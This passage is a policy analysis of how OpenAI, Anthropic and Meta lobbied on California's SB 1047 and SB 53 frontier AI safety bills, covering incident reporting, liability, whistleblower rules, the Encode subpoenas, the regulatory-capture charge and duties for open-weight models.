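SB 53 contains a limited form of what OpenAI requested. The California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal law or document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require reports to California.

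A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to the office. It then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If it fails to meet them, it violates SB 53, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer is large. If the federal rule later becomes too weak, the office must revoke the designation.

Unlike Lehane's request, this provision recognizes federal rules but not European ones, covers only incident reporting, and depends on what the developer does after making the commitment. Developers must still publish their frameworks and respect the whistleblower protections. A CAISI testing agreement would not qualify by itself, because it is a contract rather than a law, regulation or guidance document, and testing a model is not the same as reporting an incident. Under a separate provision, SB 53 does not apply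 where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An agreement that forbade a developer to disclose a test result could therefore override a duty to publish it, but the rest of the law would still apply.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the clause a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting. He asked legislators to align the law with any future federal standards, but only "while maintaining the high bar established by SB 53". He also noted that there were no national AI safety standards, so the office had little to designate when the law took effect. Singer and Phillips-Robins still saw the clause as a possible template for combining state and federal oversight. Singer was not a detached observer, since he was a lead writer of the expert report on which SB 53 drew.

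Legislators may have been responding to OpenAI's letter or to a complaint that many companies shared. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the clause without crediting any company and suggested that it might lay the groundwork for a national standard on incident reporting.

### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted a company spokesperson adding the condition "if implemented correctly". The quoted remarks fit the federal-equivalence clause, the part of the law closest to what Lehane had wanted, but are not an endorsement of the publication duties or the penalties. In August 2026, OpenAI went further and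 asked California to strengthen SB 53.

Press accounts differ on OpenAI's position before the bill was signed. Government Technology described the company as one of the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents" and cited a letter to Newsom that warned of duplicative requirements. Lima-Strong, citing Politico, wrote only that OpenAI and Meta had not openly championed the bill.

The committee's September 2025 analysis shows that OpenAI had not formally opposed SB 53, since it lists the company under neither "oppose" nor "oppose unless amended". The staff warned that some positions might be out of date, but the latest amendments had narrowed the bill, so a company that had opposed the stricter version would most likely still have been on the list.

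OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53, but Lehane had asked for an exemption that would have freed the company and most of its American competitors from the bill's main duties. For OpenAI, the effect would have been close to that of a veto, although it would still have had its obligations in Europe.

### The subpoenas to Encode

Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, was one of SB 53's three sponsors. On 10 October 2025, less than two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that OpenAI had subpoenaed him and the organization. He said a sheriff's deputy had served him the subpoena at his home at dinnertime in August, while the legislature was still considering SB 53. The subpoena sought his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

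OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk on the restructuring. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He wrote that he had waited to speak because he did not want to distract from the bill.

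Jason Kwon, who had signed the letter against SB 1047, replied on X the same day. He wrote that subpoenas are routine when an outside group involves itself in a lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode's work on both the case and SB 53. He denied that the subpoenas were about opposing regulation, and said OpenAI had commented on harmonizing SB 53 with other standards but had not opposed the bill.

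Kwon's last claim fits the committee's lists. His explanation of the subpoenas is only partly convincing. Encode had taken a side in the lawsuit, so questions about any link to Musk were to be expected. It is harder to see why a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure required a lobbyist's messages to legislators about a safety bill. Still, the demand does not prove intent to intimidate, since lawyers often ask for more than they need.

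Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was among the critics. He wrote publicly that the episode did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He argued that OpenAI had a duty to all of humanity and should not make people afraid of it.

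## Anthropic's path from conditional support for SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53

Anthropic wrote to California legislators about SB 1047 on 23 July 2024, about four weeks before OpenAI did. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, sent the seven-page letter, labelled "support if amended", to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It discussed what the bill should require and how the state should enforce it, while OpenAI's letter was mostly about which level of government should act.

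Anthropic (2024) did not support SB 1047 as then written, but it accepted the bill's premise. It thought AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it did not believe that private companies had enough incentive to manage the risk on their own. It wanted to keep the bill's "safety core," under which developers would have a safety framework, tell the public honestly how it worked, and have some reason to make it effective.

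### Deterrence instead of prescription

The July version of SB 1047 set standards that a developer's framework had to meet. The tests in it had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and the developer had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. If the state found a framework inadequate, it could sue for large penalties even though nobody had been hurt. Anthropic called this pre-harm enforcement, and proposed to replace most of it with a different system:

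1. A company whose model cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a safety framework, but the state would not decide what went into it.
2. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly police honesty, by making sure that companies published their frameworks and did not misrepresent whether they followed them.
3. If a catastrophe happened and a substandard framework had materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

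Anthropic described the liability rule as the core of the proposal. Under the proposal, the state could not have fined a developer for testing whether its model could help with cyberattacks but setting the pass mark so low that almost any model would pass. But if criminals then used the model to shut down a power grid, a court could have counted the weak test as evidence that the developer had not taken "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The prospect of that lawsuit was supposed to make the developer fix the test before releasing the model.

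Anthropic contrasted AI models with laptops to explain why developers should be liable when criminals misuse their models. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that a developer can "in principle" train a model to refuse, so it has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. How much blame a developer can fairly bear therefore depends on how well such training works in practice. Still, Anthropic was asking legislators to make it easier to sue AI developers, including Anthropic.

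Anthropic based its case against prescriptive rules largely on its own experience. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, yet still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic reasoned that if its leaders had this much trouble applying a policy they had written, a state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong precautions. Detailed rules might then lock the whole industry into poor practices. Anthropic accepted that such rules could make sense in a more mature industry.

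The same experience can support the opposite conclusion. If a company that had thought hard about its framework struggled to apply it, less careful companies would probably do worse, and Anthropic's proposal gave the state little power to make them improve. The detailed list of amendments was slightly stricter than the summary, though, because it also let the state act when a company failed to implement its own framework or when there was an imminent risk of catastrophe.

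According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Anthropic asked legislators to eliminate the proposed Frontier Model Division, a regulator that would have reviewed developers' annual certification reports. Anthropic argued that the division's mandate was broad but vague, and that officials with the wrong opinions or political agenda could harm startups and independent developers as well as large companies. It also wanted to drop a requirement that cloud providers check the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of computing power, which it said duplicated federal rules.

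Anthropic wanted whistleblower protections to cover only employees who reported false statements about a framework or failures to follow it. It argued that broader language could lead to spurious reports that leaked trade secrets, and that the rules for contractors might reach everyone from data labelers to food vendors. It also wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, because a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the problem.

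Anthropic promised to support SB 1047 if legislators made all the changes it requested. It said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some of them.

### What legislators changed

Wiener announced amendments on 15 August, when the bill passed Wicks's committee. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and later received OpenAI's subpoena while at Encode. In a 21 August letter to Newsom, Amodei placed the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). The table compares Anthropic's July requests with the amended bill, using Calvin's list and Amodei's letter.

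| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Narrow enforcement before any harm | Mostly met: civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk, but injunctions remained |
| Count the quality of a framework when judging reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly met: an existing agency took over its main duties |
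| Remove uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Stop naming deletion of a model as a remedy | Met |
| Relax the demand for detailed test plans before training | Partly met: developers had to record specific tests before release instead |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: a fixed threshold of $10 million |
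| Remove checks on cloud customers | Not met |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules | Mostly not met: contractors could use the developer's internal reporting process |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not met |

Legislators weakened the bill's penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that published no framework, or lied about the one it had, even if nobody was in danger. According to Calvin's summary of the amended bill, the attorney general could not have sought a civil penalty in that case and would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

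Others besides Anthropic contributed to the changes. Calvin credited discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers, and he wrote that both startups and larger companies had complained about the pricing rule. Many critics also disliked the Frontier Model Division. The reasonable care clause is better evidence of Anthropic's influence, because it did almost exactly what the company's central proposal called for. CoinGeek also singled out Anthropic's "comprehensive list of suggestions" among the feedback that preceded the amendments.

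### Benefits that "likely outweigh" the costs

Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill had improved "to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this.

Amodei put transparency first among the bill's benefits. Some AI companies still had no safety framework, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its tests. The bill would require every covered developer to have a framework and be honest about it, which he called a major improvement with very little downside. He also liked the link between the quality of a company's framework and its liability. He expected the bill to push companies to invest in the science of reducing AI risk, not just in making their models more powerful.

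Amodei's main remaining worry was the audits, which the July letter had not mentioned. The Government Operations Agency could now issue binding rules for private auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its general duty to take reasonable care. Although developers would not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations, Amodei feared that the agency could use its rules for auditors to prescribe safety practices indirectly, which Anthropic had wanted to prevent by having the Frontier Model Division abolished. He also thought the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm was open to overreach. The rules on cloud customers, whistleblowers and reporting deadlines still bothered him, but he thought companies could manage them if officials used good judgment.

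Kwon signed OpenAI's letter of opposition on the same day, and the two companies disagreed sharply about whether to wait for Congress. Amodei accepted that the federal government might, in theory, be best placed to handle national security risks. But he expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted Congress would act in time. He suggested that California could draw on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, which would partly answer Kwon's point about expertise.

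Press accounts often described the letter as support for the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) stated that the company had "announced its support for an amended version" of the bill, though it also reported the company's reservations. McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* quoted Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, as writing that the letter "isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits".

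The letter supports what Clark said. Its subject line names the bill but has no label such as "support", and Amodei never asked Newsom to sign. The promise in the July letter did not apply either, because legislators had made only some of the changes. The bill's promoters seem to have read the letter the same way. When the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters but did not mention Anthropic, though a frontier developer's endorsement would have been worth advertising.

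The letter still helped the case for the bill. OpenAI was telling Newsom that SB 1047 would slow innovation, while Anthropic, a direct competitor, told him that companies could manage the burden and that the benefits probably justified it.

Anthropic later described the bill less favorably. In September 2025, Amodei told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that the company had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because requiring companies to comply with precise tests would have been too rigid in a fast-moving field. That fairly summarized Anthropic's view in July 2024, but by August he had written that the amendments had "greatly reduced" its initial concerns about innovation.

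### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill

Some people who wanted strict AI regulation thought Anthropic had done the bill real damage. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that the amendments also upset some experts, who thought that technology companies had directed the changes and that the changes undermined the bill. The most detailed criticism of Anthropic's part came earlier, in response to the July letter. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk, went through the requests one at a time.

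The critic argued that pre-harm enforcement was the main way the bill could prevent a catastrophe rather than assign blame afterwards. If a company submitted a grossly inadequate testing plan, the attorney general could sue before anyone was hurt. The critic admitted it was very unclear how often this would work, and that the state could use the same power to impose unjustified costs. But a court judging a framework's quality after a disaster would have no AI experts either, so moving the decision to the courts would not obviously improve it.

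One reader commenting on the post identified a deeper problem with relying on liability. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it good reason to be careful. But if its model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe, it can pay just over 1 percent of the damage before going bankrupt. A lawsuit can do nothing worse than bankrupt the developer, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. The commenter pointed out that nuclear power plants can face penalties for unsafe practices even if no accident follows. Liability might still work if smaller catastrophes came first and made developers more careful, but there is no guarantee that they would.

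This is a serious objection, because the catastrophes Anthropic cared most about are the ones a company could not pay for. The exception for imminent catastrophic risk partly answers it, since the state could still have stepped in at the last moment. Another partial answer is in the August letter, where Amodei mentioned regulating insurance or creating a system of private regulators as alternatives to stronger liability. Another commenter on LessWrong had suggested that an insurer with billions at stake might insist on better precautions before a release. However, Anthropic had not asked legislators to add an insurance requirement to SB 1047.

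Amodei also wanted a lighter bill for a political reason. He thought one of the worst things that could happen to the field was for people to associate regulating catastrophic risk with "burdensome or illogical rules". He believed SB 1047 drew so much opposition partly because its supporters took this problem seriously only late in the process. He expected stricter rules to become more appropriate once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

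The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people believed the August amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. The bill passed, though no one can know whether it would have passed without them. Newsom then vetoed it, objecting mainly to its focus on large and expensive models. Anthropic had accepted that focus, so the changes it won did not address his main objection.

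Anthropic's argument was strongest on technical standards, where an agency could easily have chosen the wrong ones. It was much weaker as a justification for narrowing the whistleblower rules. The critic on LessWrong found it odd to suggest that a company could forbid an employee to talk to the attorney general about a model the employee reasonably believed was dangerous. Warnings from employees are more useful when nobody yet knows which precautions work. The critic also questioned whether the state could safely drop the checks on cloud customers if the federal rules rested on an executive order that the next president might repeal. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI the following January.

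### The endorsement of SB 53

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic announced that it was "endorsing SB 53". According to KQED, it was the first large AI company to back the bill. Its letter, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, urged the legislature to pass the bill. Wiener said it could be difficult to tell where many AI companies would come down on safety issues, but "Never Anthropic". Anthropic's position had been less clear a year earlier, when it gave the governor a list of SB 1047's pros and cons.

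In the announcement, Anthropic repeated its preference for federal regulation but argued that powerful AI would be developed whether or not there was "consensus in Washington". It praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. Anthropic also thought that, as models became more powerful, a developer that tested carefully and published the results might lose ground to one that did less, and so feel pressure to cut back. If the law required all large developers to disclose this information, none could gain an advantage by withholding it.

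Amodei made a similar point to KQED, saying that Anthropic already did most of what the bill required while growing quickly, so other large companies could too. This is good evidence that a company of Anthropic's size could afford to comply. It also means that the law would add little to Anthropic's own costs.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on Monday 8 September, in the last week the legislature had to pass it. Wiener had published his last major amendments the previous Friday. They dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty, simplified what developers had to disclose, and removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. They also protected companies from punishment for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic may have been ready to support the stronger version, but it publicly endorsed the bill only after these amendments had weakened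 it.

Anthropic asked for improvements in three areas, all for future work and none as a condition of its support:

- *Coverage*: the computing threshold was an acceptable start, but some powerful models might fall below it.
- *Detail*: developers should have to publish more about their tests, evaluations and mitigations.
- *Updating*: regulators should be able to change the rules as the technology developed.

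Each request conflicted with the amendments that legislators had just made. Three days earlier, legislators had removed the attorney general's power to update the law. If Anthropic had wanted regulators to keep that power, objecting before the amendments would have been more effective than asking for it back afterwards. Anthropic's list did not include restoring the audits, though in August 2024 Amodei had named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

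The larger omission was liability. SB 53 did not direct courts to consider the quality of a company's framework after a catastrophe, and Anthropic's endorsement did not ask for this, although the company had called the idea the core of its proposal in July 2024. A month after making that proposal, Amodei had called for stronger incentives alongside transparency, warning that if a law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk nothing worse than public disapproval.

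SB 53 has one harder incentive, the penalty for a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the penalty doesn't apply to a developer that follows a weak one. The maximum of $1 million per violation is also small for these companies. Anthropic's revenue in October 2025 was running at about $7 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every 75 minutes. Public embarrassment and the risk of an ordinary negligence suit probably worry a company of that size more than the fine does. A victim might use a published framework as evidence in such a suit, but SB 1047 would have made its relevance explicit.

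Anthropic did not explain in its endorsement why it had stopped asking for the liability rule. It may have concluded after the veto that a liability rule had no chance of becoming law in California, or that a transparency law was worth having on its own. Either would be a reasonable political judgment, but would not resolve Amodei's earlier objection to relying on transparency alone.

### The charge of regulatory capture

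Amodei told KQED that he liked SB 53's distinction between large and small companies because Anthropic did not want to hold back its competitors or "even just be accused" of doing so. The White House accused Anthropic of this five weeks later.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks seems to have meant that a rich company was frightening politicians into passing rules that it could afford to follow and its smaller rivals could not. This differs slightly from the usual meaning of regulatory capture, which is that an industry controls the agency meant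 to oversee it.

He was replying to Clark, who had shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman publicly defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

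Amodei (2025) answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. He wrote that hurting startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He repeated that he preferred a single federal standard. He had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because it offered no federal alternative, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it. He considered selling advanced chips to China a far greater threat to American leadership than one state law for the largest companies.

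The text of SB 53 mostly supports Amodei's claim that startups are exempt. The law applies only to companies that train frontier models, so it does not affect a startup that builds its product on Claude. But Amodei overstated the exemption, because smaller companies that train frontier models still have the law's lighter duties. These are the startups most likely to become Anthropic's direct competitors.

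Industry groups unintentionally helped Amodei. According to the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained in a joint letter that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful and potentially risky model. The groups had their own reasons for wanting the bill to reach further, but it would have been strange for them to make this complaint if the bill's main effect had been to crush startups.

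Anthropic's proposals shaped both California bills, and its endorsement certainly helped SB 53, but the claim that it was "principally responsible" for state regulation fits the history badly. Wiener introduced SB 1047 without Anthropic's support, and the company spent that summer trying to narrow it. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, dozens of organizations supported it, and Wiener based it on recommendations from experts chosen by Newsom. Clark had also criticized New York's RAISE Act.

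The charge of fear-mongering is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's letters. In July 2024, Anthropic told legislators that existing AI systems were in most cases not yet capable of catastrophic harm, and asked them to remove a regulator and several of the strictest provisions from the bill. A company trying to scare a state into burdening its rivals would be unlikely to do either. Anthropic did warn that the danger was probably close, and a sincere warning can also be good for business. The letters are not enough to determine what its leaders privately hoped to gain.

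Sacks had a stronger point about Anthropic's interests than about startups. Anthropic already published a framework and detailed reports on its models, while some competitors did less. A law requiring everyone to do so would raise its rivals' costs more than its own, and Anthropic openly argued for a level playing field. But those rivals were other large developers, and requiring them to meet a standard Anthropic already met is not obviously unfair if the standard is worth meeting, even though it burdens them. The exemption Anthropic proposed did not benefit Anthropic itself, whose revenue was far above the limit.

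Anthropic has since announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the expert group whose report Wiener used for SB 53, will join the company as its first chief global affairs officer. People who suspect regulatory capture often look for this kind of move between public and private roles. But the experts had disagreed with Anthropic on the issue at the center of Sacks's complaint. Their report cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, such as the revenue exemption Anthropic had promoted.

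Amodei spent some of the following weeks trying to repair relations with the administration. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that he met Trump officials and a bipartisan group of senators in Washington on 4 December 2025 to discuss AI policy and export controls.

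## Meta's objections to state frontier AI bills

Meta's objection to SB 1047 came from how the company distributed its models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models private, so they could watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw a model. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone could download, modify and run them without Meta knowing. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times. Meta argued that a developer can't control what other people do with a published model, and that holding the developer responsible for their actions would discourage it from publishing.

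For months Meta mostly let trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress speak for it. On 25 June 2024, Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent a letter criticizing SB 1047 to Newsom's staff and key lawmakers. According to Korte and Gardiner's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), this was the first time the company had spoken out about state AI regulation.

### What Meta said about SB 1047

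Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely. But he thought the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI, because it would effectively make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent. He expected developers to respond by keeping their models closed, which could leave the market with only a handful. Startups that couldn't afford to train a model would then lose one of their main ways to compete.

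Wiener replied the same day that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements were true, but neither addressed Sherman's argument that startups would suffer indirectly if Meta stopped publishing models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* had reported the same fear among startups earlier that month. In August, Lofgren told Wiener in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that developers' "natural response" would be to stop releasing open-source models. Meta had an obvious interest in the argument, but many people who didn't share that interest also found it convincing.

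There was also some evidence that Meta would hold a product back. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that Lofgren and other members of Congress had cited Meta's recent decision to withhold multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe because of similar rules.

Sherman's other main objection was that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he wrote that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill required, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. This was a fair description of the science in 2024, but the bill let each developer design its own tests, so Meta would not have failed for lack of an official benchmark. The real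 difficulty was that Meta could not be sure its tests were good enough until a court had judged them.

In early August, Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told members of the Los Angeles Times editorial board that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Anthropic had just sent legislators a long list of proposed edits, and the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, had also suggested some. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked that the bill include exceptions for open-source models and impose duties only where developers had control.

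McKinley's remark makes more sense if Meta objected to the bill's basic design. Legislators could limit the shutdown duty in a few words, but they could hardly leave misuse of published models out of a bill meant to make developers take care to prevent catastrophic misuse. When legislators announced their August amendments a week later, Meta declined to discuss them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

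Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected much more strongly than Sherman. He asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", and The Nation (2024) quoted his warning that without open-source AI, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." On X, he called the existential risks that motivate such regulation an illusion promoted by a few think tanks.

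LeCun's argument was separate from Sherman's and fits awkwardly with it. If catastrophes are very unlikely, so is liability for one, and Meta should have been less worried about the bill. The positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Meta would have had to pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if no catastrophe ever happened. But Sherman accepted in the letter that safe development of powerful models was a goal worth sharing, while LeCun's comments gave legislators little reason to pursue it.

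### Which duties followed a published model

In the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed, the term "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned versions. A Llama model large enough to fall under the bill would have had derivatives on thousands of computers that Meta had never seen. The table shows which of Meta's duties would have extended to those derivatives.

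| Duty on the original developer | Did it extend to copies that other people controlled? |
|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft and misuse | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Test for catastrophic risk before release | Yes, including the risk from later modifications |
| Take reasonable care to build in safeguards | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to make harmful acts traceable to the model | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
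| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes, the risk from copies counted |

The shutdown duty therefore did not prevent developers from publishing weights, though this was less clear when Sherman wrote. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) said that developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled, and that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". But the definition it summarized applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. Legislators later applied them to both. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* listed opponents' claims about the scope of the "kill switch" as false, which was correct for the final text but less clearly so for the June version.

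Responsibility is harder to assign when someone fine-tunes a published model. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for any fine-tuned version that cost less than $10 million in computing. On that reading, the developer would have been responsible for a version that a criminal spent $50,000 retraining so that it no longer refused to help with weapons. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties of its developer.

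Wiener presented the $10 million fine-tuning threshold as a concession to the open-source community, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported it the same way. It would have helped small companies that fine-tune models, since *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that they would have had no obligations as developers. It would have helped Meta much less, because very few people spend $10 million on fine-tuning, and Meta would have remained responsible for nearly every modified version of its model. A lower threshold would have been better for Meta but worse for startups.

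Read literally, the bill's final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but stayed below the computing limit. The criminal's $50,000 version would then have been neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This was probably a drafting mistake, and Meta would still have had to consider such a version. Before training began, a developer had to describe how its tests would assess "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost.

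The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's creation or release of a model had not caused or materially enabled. Meta would therefore not have been liable merely because a terrorist had used Llama for a task such as drafting an email. According to the section-by-section summary, judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's help.

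Even so, the bill would have burdened Meta more than a closed developer. If tests showed that a model could help build a pathogen once someone had removed its safeguards, OpenAI could still offer the model through its own service and watch for suspicious requests. Meta would have had no comparable protection after publishing the weights, so it might have had to keep them private. Sherman was right about that effect, but it was not necessarily a flaw. A developer can't recall a published model after discovering that it is dangerous, which is a good reason to demand more care before release. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thought the August amendments did little for open-source communities and were "more about optics than substance".

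### The reply from the bill's author and sponsors

Wiener's best answer, which he gave Kelsey Piper (2024) in July, was that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. He said he had never heard a rebuttal to this. Piper compared it to suing the maker of a car engine whose faulty design contributes to a crash. By contrast, in GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz likened the bill to blaming car manufacturers for "every accident caused by a driver who's modified their car".

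Midha's version exaggerated the bill, which required reasonable care and covered only catastrophic harm. But Wiener understated how much the bill would change the law. Under existing law, a victim suing for negligence would have had to persuade a court that Meta owed a duty of care over a criminal's use of a modified model. SB 1047 stated that duty outright and would have let the attorney general seek an injunction before anyone was hurt.

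Critics, including the AI Alliance, also wanted legislators to regulate how people use AI instead of how developers build models. Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, answered that the worst uses were already crimes. In Transformer's *Wiener*, he said of a terrorist group planning a catastrophe that "the fact that you’ve made that illegal is not going to stop them". His answer is convincing for the harms in SB 1047, because rules on use work badly against someone willing to commit mass murder, and the developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the attack. Such rules work well against an employer that screens job applicants with a biased model, because the employer can be found and has something to lose.

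### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 left out most of what Meta had objected to. It did not make developers liable for harms caused by their models, and Wiener designed it not to burden people who fine-tune or use open models, as TechCrunch reported in *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. The July 2025 amendments required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that they had no duty to keep that ability. The law's security rules concern unreleased weights, so a company doesn't breach them by publishing a model.

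Meta's tone changed accordingly. While SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan told TechCrunch that the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation. He called the bill a step in that direction, with room for improvement. Unlike Anthropic, Meta does not appear in the committee's September list of supporters, so AllMind's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* overstates Meta's position when it lists both companies as supporters. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta again called it a positive step towards balanced regulation.

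That same September, as Meta set up an election committee to back AI-friendly state candidates, its vice president of public policy, Brian Rice, complained of a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations. This was close to OpenAI's argument for national rules. In New York, the AI Alliance advertised against the RAISE Act, which is only indirect evidence of Meta's own view. Meta's stated position after SB 53 was therefore that it could accept a state disclosure law but not many different state laws.

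### The refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice

Two months before welcoming SB 53, Meta refused to sign the EU Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July 2025. He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, and that this overreach would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe. He cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the Act.

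Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty resembles Sherman's about missing standards. Meta's rejection of the Code also suggests that inconsistent state rules were not its only concern, because the Code offered developers one set of commitments for the whole European Union. The Code's stricter rules on assessing models and reporting to a regulator better explain why Meta responded differently to it than to SB 53.

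### Muse Spark and the open-weight argument

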